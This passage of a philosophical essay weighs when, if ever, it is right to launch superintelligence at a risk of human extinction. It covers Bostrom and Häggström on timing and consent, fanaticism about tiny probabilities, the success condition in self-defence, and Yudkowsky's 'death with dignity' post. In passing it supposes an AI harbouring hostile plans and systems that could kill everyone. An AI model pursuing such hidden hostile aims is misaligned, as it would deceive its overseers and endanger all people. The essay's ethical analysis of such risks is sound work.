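Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how much counting future people increases the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they count too, the expected loss from the same risk is ten billion lives, which is more than the present world population. Häggström does not base his own argument on this calculation. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

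Even a much weaker concern for the future changes Bostrom's results. The reader who corrected his table also worked out how long people should wait if they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. Every delay in the table becomes at least four years. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, for example, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, which cuts life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

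This removes much of the case for haste, but giving up a tenth is a larger sacrifice than it sounds. The drop from 1,120 years of life to 1,008 is an average. Most people would lose nothing by the delay, but hundreds of millions would die during those 11 years and lose everything that a successful launch could have given them.

### Many deaths or one extinction

Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares relies on the point that everyone now alive will die if nobody cures ageing, just as they would if superintelligence caused human extinction. But when people die one at a time, others survive to bring up their children and carry on their work, whereas extinction would end the children's lives and the work too.

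This should matter even to someone who counts only existing people, because existing people care about what happens after they die. Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a calculation of life-years includes neither wish. Bostrom reasonably replied that people who care about their children have a reason to prefer a later launch, but those who care about their ageing parents have a reason to prefer an earlier one. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never do.

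Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could be understood more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also applied his reasoning to a case in which someone could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years each, but only by killing the other 97 per cent now. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than at present, so the deal would pass Bostrom's simplest test. The reader thought that people would overwhelmingly find it reprehensible. He added that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the 3 per cent who survived the killing could have descendants.

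In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he meant only to show that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97 per cent, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as aversion to risk. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

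Bostrom himself considers the model behind the 97 per cent figure too simple, but the reader pointed out that the timing model has the same problem. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best launch date still carries a 32 per cent risk, which in life-years is no different from killing 32 per cent of people for certain. The distinction between killing and allowing death is important, as it was in the trolley cases, but it does not help the developers much, because they would be launching the system themselves. The fact that extinction treats everyone equally is not much of an advantage either. A rise in average life expectancy therefore counts in favour of a launch but is not enough to justify it.

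### What people would choose

Häggström doubts that people want the bargain. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent risk. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, and people who answered that way might not believe that anyone could offer them such a long life.

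Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because they may misjudge the risks or give the answer that sounds respectable. To argue against the idea that extra years are worth little after about 70, he also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence for his point, but it also suggests that very old people are reluctant to give up time they already have, even for a large benefit.

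Someone could reply that people are confused and would accept the bargain if they understood it. Häggström regards this as paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone for a chance to give people very long lives.

### The taxi and the lifting bridge

Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a passenger riding in a taxi with his two closest family members. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so the passenger would have to be insane to agree.

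Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. He acknowledges three differences. Nobody had a reliable probability of catastrophe for GPT-5, the possible benefit and harm were both vastly greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. GPT-5 came out without causing a catastrophe, but that does not settle whether releasing it was right, because a driver who landed the jump safely would still have been reckless.

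The taxi passengers are not dying and would gain only five minutes, so the example omits Bostrom's main point, that people are already dying and have much to gain. The surgery example omits Häggström's main concern, that some people would be risking everyone's life. A heart patient decides for himself, and his family survives if he dies.

Häggström does not demand zero risk. He discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2 per cent, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't give a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying the same limit separately to every new system. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving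 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly less than half.

### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

Informed consent in medicine means a patient understands the risks and is free to refuse. Häggström does not think this rule can apply directly to a project that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could stop the project, and such vetoes would have prevented much of the technology that has made people richer. If nobody has a veto, some people will bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström quotes Sven Ove Hansson's view that it would be inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

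Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. In the 2025 paper, he means elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Kulveit made a similar complaint on the forum, that the paper leaves the timing of the surgery to a utilitarian planner and gives no place to the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideally legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it gives nobody the authority to act on the result. A surgeon who is right that an operation would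 lengthen a patient's life still may not perform it if the patient refuses.

A majority cannot consent for the minority in the medical sense, because nobody can waive another adult's right to refuse. A vote can still authorize a government to impose a risk, as when a legislature approves a road on which some people will predictably die. People who voted against the road usually have to accept it, but the risk to each of them is small, they can use the road too, and they can campaign to close it later. If a launch carried a large risk of extinction, the people who voted against it might share in the benefits, but the risk to each would be large and they could never reverse the decision.

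Voters would also have different interests. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose success would leave everyone with 60 years to live. By the earlier formula, a woman with ten years left would lengthen her expected life by accepting any risk below 83 per cent, while a child who already has 60 years left should accept none. The child has no vote, and parents may agree to dangerous surgery for their child only for the child's own good. The conflict nearly disappears if success would leave everyone with 1,400 years, because then even the child's threshold is about 96 per cent, but voters would disagree about whether to believe that forecast.

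The support of a solid majority is a reasonable minimum for taking such a risk, since otherwise a few executives would decide for everyone. Majority support would make a small risk much easier to justify, but it could hardly justify a risk of 30 or 50 per cent to children or to people who had voted against taking it.

### Whether refusing also imposes a risk

Nobody has consented to dying of old age either, and a ban on superintelligence might deny some people the only treatment that could save them. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether such a ban would harm those people. One argued that slower medical progress is only "a forgone benefit", and that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not harm the patients, unlike a factory that gives them cancer. Another replied that a government that forbids the research is more like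 a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating.

He was right that forbidding something is different from declining to do it. A company's decision not to build superintelligence imposes no new risk on anyone, but a government that stops every company from building it bears some responsibility for the people the technology would have saved. But the surgeon in the example endangers only his patient. A dying man has a strong claim to try a dangerous drug, and a much weaker claim to a treatment that might kill everyone else in the hospital. He still has some claim, and it would be wrong to refuse him if the danger to the others were one in a trillion.

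Both launching and refusing need a justification, but launching needs a stronger one because it exposes people to a new danger that they cannot avoid. Those who want to delay have to explain why the added safety is worth the deaths that will occur meanwhile. In any vote, people would need to know both the risk of extinction and the likely number of deaths from waiting. They should also be able to vote again as the evidence changed, since a decision to wait could be reversed for everyone still alive.

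## How small a chance of success can justify acting

Most people who worry about extinction will never decide when to launch superintelligence, and can at best vote or take up work that has a small chance of making a difference. Whether a small chance is good enough depends greatly on who is harmed if the effort fails. A mathematician who leaves her research for such work loses mainly her own time, while a commander who shells a village for a small chance of success kills people who never agreed to it.

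Jacob Tsimerman gambled with his own career. In 2026 he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up research to work on AI safety. He did so partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone, and partly because he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September he announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term.

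Gowers's figure of more than eight million lives assumes that mathematicians as a group cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent. If 10,000 of them share the work equally, each lowers the probability by one in ten million, which saves 800 lives in expectation. Few other careers save that many. Yet any one of these mathematicians could almost certainly have done something else without changing the outcome.

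### Tiny chances of enormous goods

When people choose by expected value, a large enough prize can make up for any chance, however small. This result is usually called fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that, for any sure good worth *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, some finite prize *V* is so large that a chance *ε* of winning it is better than having *v* for certain. Under expected value, the gamble is better whenever *ε* × *V* is greater than *v*. If the sure good is saving one life and the chance is one in a trillion, the prize must be saving more than a trillion lives.

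In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000 to give. She is certain that one charity would use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research on positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the far future. Her gift has a minute chance of leading to a way of running minds on positronium, and so to infinitely many blissful lives. By expected value, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, although she will almost certainly have let somebody die for nothing. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) applies the same idea to disasters, stating that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. People who want to prevent extinction therefore face the problem as much as people who hope for a utopia.

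*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to simply reject expected value. A dying woman has a ticket that will give her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Every exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers her chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent, so each one looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, she dies that night with a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

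Each exchange multiplies her expected years of life by 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so expected value recommends all of them. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this is not a peculiarity of expected value. Every theory of such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- *Recklessness*: a tiny enough chance never rules out a gamble, because some finite prize would make it better than any sure good.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
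- *Non-transitivity*: one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that no number of extra years could be worth more than 100 points to the woman, and that the prize on her present ticket is worth 99.95. The next prize can be worth at most 100, and 0.999 × 100 is 99.9, which is less than 99.95, so she should stop. A ceiling is fairly believable for one person's extra years of life. Beckstead and Thomas find it much less believable for other goods, and they especially doubt that suffering has a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become any less bad.

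Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse than fanaticism. One of his arguments builds on Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt. If there is a ceiling on how good the world's history can be, the value of saving people now depends on how close history has already come to it. A donor would then have to find out how many happy ancient Egyptians there were before she could choose a charity, although nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often rank two gambles one way while knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more.

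He distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors, for example, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it applies equally to the devil's bargains, since nobody can intuitively grasp the difference between 10 to the power of 1,000 years and ten times as many.

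Reckless theories also have serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that they conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is at least as good as another in every respect, and that they rank any chance of an infinite prize above every finite good. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests a position in between, on which a person may have no settled preference between the sure good and the long shot. This seems the most defensible attitude to chances like one in 10¹⁰⁰. On this view, the donor can buy the bednets without claiming to know exactly where the long shot stops being worthwhile.

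### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a simpler solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested the same thing in the early eighteenth century as an answer to the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and doubles with every further toss. The expected winnings are ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 and so on. Each term adds $1, and there are infinitely many terms, so the total has no limit. A person guided by expected winnings would give everything she owned to play, even though half the time she would get only $2 back. If she ignores any prize with less than a one-in-a-million chance, only the first 19 prizes count, and the game is worth $19.

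The proposal also deals with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger says, without evidence, that something unimaginably bad will happen unless you give him five dollars. Under the proposal, any chance that he is telling the truth is small enough to ignore.

The main difficulty with ignoring small chances is that they add up, so whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on how one divides the total. If people should ignore chances below one in a million, each of the 10,000 mathematicians should treat her one-in-ten-million contribution as worthless. All of them would stay at home, although together they could have lowered the probability of extinction by one in 1,000. Monton's defenders could reply that the mathematicians should consider the project as a whole. But his defenders would then need a rule about which acts belong together, and if people may combine enough similar acts,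 hardly any chance will be small enough to ignore.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out another problem with giving an unlikely event a probability of zero. Somebody who does this will not take any bet on the event. She would refuse to pay a penny for a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion dollars, which has an expected value of $100.

Ordinary precautions show that any minimum chance of success needed to justify acting would have to be very low, at least for single acts. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and still thinks it sensible to wear a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that this is not fanatical, but treats the seatbelt as a way to reduce a person's overall risk from driving. Over 50,000 such journeys, that risk would be about one in 2,000. Fastening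 a seatbelt also takes almost no effort, so the habit doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

### Why one in 1,000 is different

A person can take a chance of one in 1,000 seriously without accepting fanaticism. People insure their houses against less likely losses. In the devil's game, the woman could make about 6,900 exchanges before her chance fell that low, and she would still have more than 43,000 left. Gowers's argument also does not require infinitely many lives or a civilisation that lasts a trillion years, because he counts the eight billion people now alive. Someone who followed Monton and ignored every chance below one in a million could still think the mathematicians' project as a whole worthwhile.

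The argument is weakest in assuming that the chance is one in 1,000, a figure Gowers offers only as a supposition. If the mathematicians would lower the risk by only one in a billion, the expected benefit falls from eight million lives to eight. That might still be worth a few people's careers, but hardly 10,000. If the figure were one in a trillion, the expected benefit would be less than a hundredth of a life, and the argument could work only by counting enormous numbers of future people. The research might also do harm, for example by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. A project with a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing extinction and a 0.2 per cent chance of causing it has a net benefit of 0.1 per cent, the same as Gowers's one in 1,000, but a small error in either figure could reverse the result.

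Critics sometimes accuse AI safety advocates of arguing, like the mugger, that a disaster is worth preventing however unlikely it is. Speyer replies that none of the major advocates has said this. But he warns that people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed do make the mugger's argument if they justify pursuing a tiny chance of survival by how good a surviving civilisation would be. Someone who thinks the odds are that low may reasonably ask whether she would rather spend her remaining time with friends. Speyer doubts that they are, because so much about the future is unknown.

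When someone risks only what is hers, doubts about acting on a small chance of success affect whether the gamble is wise much more than whether it is allowed. She wrongs nobody by giving up a career for a project that fails. Even a donor who funds positronium research instead of malaria prevention has not harmed the person who dies of malaria, though she could have saved him and may have had a duty to do so.

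### The success condition

Someone who harms other people for a small chance of success has much more to justify. The success condition requires a harmful defence or war to have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, states that in self-defence an act that would otherwise be wrong is justified only if it is likely to prevent the threat. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, explains that the philosopher Daniel Statman distinguishes two versions of the condition. The objective version requires that the defence actually succeed, and the subjective version requires that the defender reasonably believe it will.

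The case for requiring a reasonable chance of success is easiest to understand in war. A war that achieves its aim may save more people than it kills, whereas one that fails kills people for little or no benefit. The usual objection is that the condition favours the strong. It seems to imply that a small country would be wrong to resist a large one, and it could encourage aggressors to arm themselves until nobody is permitted to resist them. International law does not impose this condition on defensive wars. As *Against the Odds* notes, Ukraine had legal permission to fight when Russian troops crossed its border in February 2022.

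*Against the Odds* (2024), a post with the same title on the Blog of the APA, replies that a war differs from a boxing match between two countries. A boxer may take on a champion he cannot beat, because only he will get hurt, but a government that fights a hopeless war sacrifices other people's lives, and its soldiers are under orders to fight. This answers most of the worry about favouring the strong, because the aggressor remains in the wrong and the condition limits what the victims' government may demand of its own people.

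Suzanne Uniacke makes a similar distinction in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014). Most philosophers think a person may defend herself even when she will probably fail, but just war theory requires a reasonable prospect of success. Uniacke defends this difference and traces it to assumptions about political authority.

Even in personal self-defence, a low chance of success matters, because it affects which harm is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) imagines a victim who can either kill her attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of saving her life, or break his arm, with a 10 per cent chance. Killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm would work 70 per cent of the time, it is much less clear that she may kill him. But if no harm she could inflict would save her, then none is necessary to save her, and it seems to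 follow that she must submit.

### The Warsaw Ghetto uprising

Statman thought this conclusion shocking, and in 2008 he used the Warsaw Ghetto uprising to show why. The Germans had deported 265,000 people from the ghetto to the death camp at Treblinka. About 50,000 Jews were left, according to *Defiance and Rebellion during the Holocaust*, published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. In April 1943 they resisted, and two underground organisations did most of the fighting. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* cites the historian Yisrael Gutman's count of about 750 fighters. They had few resources and no outside support, and they held out for almost a month.

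The fighters knew that they were almost certainly going to die. One of their leaders said that they were fighting for "three lines in history". Hardly anyone can believe that they had no right of self-defence to kill the soldiers who had come to take them to Treblinka, but this follows if killing in self-defence is justified only when it is likely to save the victim. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* describes how some rabbis criticised the uprising, but a person can question whether the fighters chose wisely without thinking that they wronged the Germans.

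Statman keeps the success condition but changes what counts as success. An aggressor who treats people as objects attacks their honour as well as their lives. Victims who fight back show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. In Statman's view, resisting is enough to reaffirm the victims' honour, so the fighters were certain to achieve that aim even though they had almost no chance of saving their lives.

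### Whether honour can justify killing

Helen Frowe accepts a limited version of this answer, which Joseph Bowen sets out in *Necessity and Liability*. She thinks being treated as someone who may be harmed is a lesser wrong than suffering the harm, so defending one's honour justifies less force than defending one's life. She also thinks victims may use force to defend their honour only while the attack continues, which rules out revenge the next day.

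Bowen doubts that honour explains even this much. If the insult to a person's honour comes only with the physical attack, avoiding the attack also avoids the insult. If it comes earlier, her honour has already suffered by the time she fights, and it is too late to prevent the insult. The Germans had insulted the Jews of Warsaw long before April 1943. The fighters could still express their equal worth, but that is different from defending it. In *Defending Honor and Beyond* (2018), Kimberly Ferzan similarly argues that the kind of act Frowe describes has expressive rather than defensive value.

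If the point is to express something, it is also unclear why anyone has to die. Øverland thinks a person saves his honour through his attitude to what he faces, not by firing a few futile shots. Hereth turns this into a dilemma: either the Jews who did not fight kept their honour, so killing was not necessary to preserve it, or they lost it. Hereth finds it morally atrocious to say that they lost it, or to say the same of a rape victim who does not resist. This is a very good objection to Statman. Statman could answer that honour is at stake in different ways for different people, but he would then have to explain why a fighter's feeling that he must kill makes killing necessary.

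Øverland better explains why the fighters did no wrong by arguing that culpable aggressors have a weaker claim to protection. If a murderer's life counts for much less than his victim's in this situation, even a very small chance of stopping him may be enough. This explanation is incomplete because it still requires some chance of success. Other philosophers have tried to fill the gap by treating futile resistance as a protest or as giving the aggressor what he deserves. Statman was less confident in his own solution than in the existence of the puzzle.

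None of these answers helps much when the resistance would kill an innocent person. According to the Encyclopedia, an attacker may have to bear more harm than he threatens, but harming a bystander requires a lesser-evil justification. Suppose a fighter in the ghetto could fire at a soldier only by also killing a child, and the shot would save nobody. His honour could not justify the shot. If Frowe is right, his honour matters less than his life, and he would not be permitted to kill the child even to save his life.

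A hopeless war is harder to defend than the ghetto uprising because it imposes much more on other people. Øverland observes that wars normally kill innocent people and soldiers who bear little blame, and that normally only a likelihood of success can justify this. A government that fights on for the nation's honour is asking those people to die for that honour. The Germans had already condemned the ghetto fighters' neighbours to death, though the fighting may have deprived some of them of a chance to hide.

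### Killing a bystander for a chance of saving five

Suppose five people are trapped in a burning building. A rescuer can blow a hole in the wall, which has a 10 per cent chance of letting the five escape but will certainly kill a bystander who cannot get out of the way. In expectation, this saves 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 lives and kills one person, so it is worse than doing nothing by half a life.

If *p* is the chance of success, the expected number of lives saved is 5*p*. At 20 per cent, this equals the one life lost. At 25 per cent, the rescuer would save 1.25 lives on average for every one she took, and someone who counted only lives would tell her to go ahead.

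Killing the bystander takes more than a net saving of lives to justify, because his right not to be killed would carry no weight if any net saving could override it. Even at a 25 per cent chance of success, he would die for nothing three times out of four. In the illustrative model used earlier for the trolley, killing one person as a side effect was justified only if it saved at least three lives. If three expected lives are enough, rather than three certain ones, 5*p* must be at least 3, so the rescuer needs a 60 per cent chance of success. The required chance falls as the number of people who could be saved rises.

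| People who might be saved | Chance at which the rescuer breaks even | Chance needed to save three lives in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | about 1 in 2.7 billion |

The last row is another case of fanaticism, but here the harm falls on other people. Suppose that saving three lives can justify killing one bystander, and that eight million expected lives are as good as eight million certain ones. Then a 0.1 per cent cut in the risk of extinction, which saves eight million expected lives, could justify killing more than 2.6 million bystanders. Almost nobody would accept that, including people who think the same cut is well worth a mathematician's career. So proportionality cannot depend only on the benefit multiplied by its probability.

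Requiring a fixed minimum chance of success would block the conclusion. If no one may kill a bystander without at least an even chance of success, killing the 2.6 million is ruled out. But the rescuer would then have to refuse a 49 per cent chance of saving a million people and accept a 50 per cent chance of saving six. This is another form of timidity, and it is no more attractive here than in the devil's game. A more plausible rule would require a larger expected benefit, relative to the harm, as the chance of success falls. This avoids a sudden cut-off but leaves open whether a large enough prize could make up for any chance of success, however small.

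Another reason to be strict about small chances is practical. The bystander's death is certain, but the chance of success is an estimate, usually made by someone who badly wants the plan to work. A rescuer who believes her chance is 60 per cent when it is really 10 per cent kills one person to save, on average, half a life. Underestimating a 90 per cent chance by the same amount, as 40 per cent, matters much less, because at worst she misses a rescue that she had reason to doubt. She should therefore have good evidence for her estimate before she harms anyone, and a supposition like Gowers's would not be enough.

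The required chance of success changes if the harm is uncertain too. If the explosion had only a 10 per cent chance of killing the bystander, it would save 0.5 lives in expectation and take 0.1, a ratio of five to one. The bystander would also have less to complain of than a man who is sure to die, because he would probably survive. If the person standing by the wall were the arsonist who had locked the five inside, and they could escape only if the rescuer killed him, a 10 per cent chance of success might well be enough even if he were certain to die.

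## "Death with dignity" and its critics in the AI debate

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". MIRI had long worked on alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what people actually want. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody was going to solve it in time. He argued that even if two leading companies understood the danger and stopped, a third would build the deadly system a year or so later. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling humanity's chances would "only take them from 0% to 0%".

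People who believe that nothing they can do will make survival likely may find it hard to keep working. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three responses. They can change their psychology so that a tiny improvement is enough to motivate them, change their beliefs and decide that some plan will probably work, or change their goal. Yudkowsky changes the goal from survival to making survival a little more likely, which a person can always try to do, and he calls each gain dignity. For example, a researcher who learns to detect hostile plans inside an AI has added some dignity even if the company ignores her warning, because without her there would have been no warning to heed.

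Yudkowsky also advises people not to assume whatever would make their plans work, and he argues that desperation is no excuse for lying or other wrongdoing. Someone can take this advice without adopting the substitute goal or sharing his estimate of the odds.

The date made some readers wonder whether he was serious. At the end of the post, an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its staff did not all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In the colleague's survey a year earlier, the five MIRI staff who responded had put the risk of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

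Yudkowsky had also been saying much the same for months, so his pessimism and the substitute goal were both sincere. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects passages from late 2021 and early 2022. In November 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could only prepare for an unknown miracle, meaning a discovery that his view of the problem was wrong in some helpful way, and that the best preparation was probably "trying to die with more dignity".

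### Log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of one in three gives odds of ⅓ ÷ ⅔, or one half. Log odds are the logarithm of that number. If *p* is the chance of success,

log odds = log₂[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
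|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 1 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 67% | about 1 bit | about 17 percentage points |

The two gains are equal in log odds, but the second adds over 160 times as much probability.

Log odds are useful because small early gains in probability may make large gains possible later. If humanity starts with a 0.1 per cent chance, ten gains of one bit, each doubling the odds, would raise it to just over 50 per cent. The first five would add only three percentage points, and the last five would add more than 47. Someone who looked only at the probability might give up halfway, just before the increases became large.

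Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures agree about any choice between known chances. They can disagree when a plan might leave the chance either higher or lower. Suppose one plan is sure to give humanity a 1 per cent chance, while another is equally likely to give it 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

| Plan | Mean chance of survival | Mean log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1% | 1% | −6.63 |
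| Even gamble | ½ × 3% + ½ × 0.1% = 1.55% | ½ × (−5.02) + ½ × (−9.96) = −7.49 |

The gamble gives humanity the better chance of surviving but has the lower mean log odds. Judged by mean log odds, it is no better than a guaranteed 0.55 per cent chance of survival.

A commenter on the post used a similar example to argue that the goal is incoherent. Before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out, humanity has a 1.55 per cent chance, which is −5.99 in log odds. The figure falls to −7.49 only if one averages the log odds of each result. A person who wanted the highest average could therefore have a reason to avoid learning humanity's chances, even when the information would help her.

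The reply in the discussion compared log odds to a gambler's money. Suppose she can stake all her money on a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. One such bet raises her expected wealth by 2 per cent, but ten in a row would ruin her more than 99 per cent of the time. If she expects more opportunities to bet, she should stake only part of her money. Similarly, people who expect more chances to improve the odds should avoid gambles that could leave them with almost nothing to build on.

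This is right if enough later work is coming. Suppose it will add six bits whichever plan people choose now. The sure 1 per cent then grows to 39 per cent, while the gamble ends at 66 or 6 per cent, an average of 36. With only five more bits, the gamble is still better, averaging 26 per cent against 24 for the sure option. But someone who can count on six more bits should not say that humanity has a 1 per cent chance today, because with that work included the chance is already 39 per cent. Another commenter made the general point that a person who really expects to keep gaining log odds should be more hopeful already.

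So log odds are a good way to track progress but a poor final goal. If the gamble were humanity's last chance to act, people should take it, because a 1.55 per cent chance is better than a 1 per cent chance. Yudkowsky seems to agree in practice. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50 per cent, because extra effort mattered more then. That reasoning is based on probability, since one bit of log odds is worth the same whatever the starting chance.

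### Surrender or clear sight

Many readers disliked the slogan even if they accepted the reasoning. One commenter wrote that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. If people did survive, this commenter did not want to look back and find that dignity had become the goal. Others warned that open despair would drive away outsiders whose help the field needed.

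Yudkowsky explicitly rejects surrender. He considers whether dying with dignity means accepting death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, and answers "Don't be ridiculous", since giving up would not improve the odds. He recommends accepting that failure is likely, but not ceasing to resist it. The commenters have a stronger case when they say that the slogan suggests the opposite of what he meant.

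Ladish makes this criticism most carefully in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival. But when he searched for the phrase "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He pictures such a patient as peaceful but no longer fighting to survive, and finds the image demotivating.

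His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card, or a mistake by the opponent, that would still let a losing player win. When a player is far behind, trying to limit her losses usually just means losing more slowly. She does better to work out which cards could save her and play so that drawing one of them would win the game, even though she probably won't draw one.

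Ladish concedes that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the attitude differs. A good player who knows she will probably lose still stays alert until the game is over. He thinks people can face terrible odds the same way, without giving up hope, and says imagining a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning.

The best defence of Yudkowsky's phrase is that it helps people see their situation clearly. People who have already accepted that they will probably fail can face bad news, while those who need to believe in a way out will be tempted to invent one. One reader added that people at the centre of a crisis should not be confronting the danger emotionally for the first time. Another argued that when every plan seems to leave the chance of success near zero, it may be easier to tell which of two plans is more dignified than which is more likely to work. That could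 be true of plans that differ in care and honesty, but choosing between two technical projects this way would be risky.

The evidence about motivation is anecdotal and mixed. One reader decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no plan. Another participant had just spoken to a leading researcher who was less motivated after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A third had needed time to mourn, but thought mourning was the wrong mood for daily work. If the strategies are the same, people can use whichever phrase helps them. Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI gave roughly this advice, and Ladish also accepts that the other phrase may suit some people.

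Yudkowsky uses "dignity" partly to mean composure. In his later post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he writes that going insane because the world is ending would be a boring cliché and beneath his dignity. When journalists ask how he copes, he sometimes answers that he remembers it is not about him.

### Planning for success without assuming it

Suppose a researcher has a scheme that can work only if some unlikely claim is true. She reasons that everyone will die anyway if the claim is false, so she may as well assume it is true. Yudkowsky thinks this is a way of escaping an unpleasant reality, and he gives several reasons against it.

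One problem is that people rarely stop at a single assumption. When they meet another fact that would doom the scheme, they assume it away too. If the researcher makes five independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being real. Yudkowsky says that even if the argument were sound, she could use it only once.

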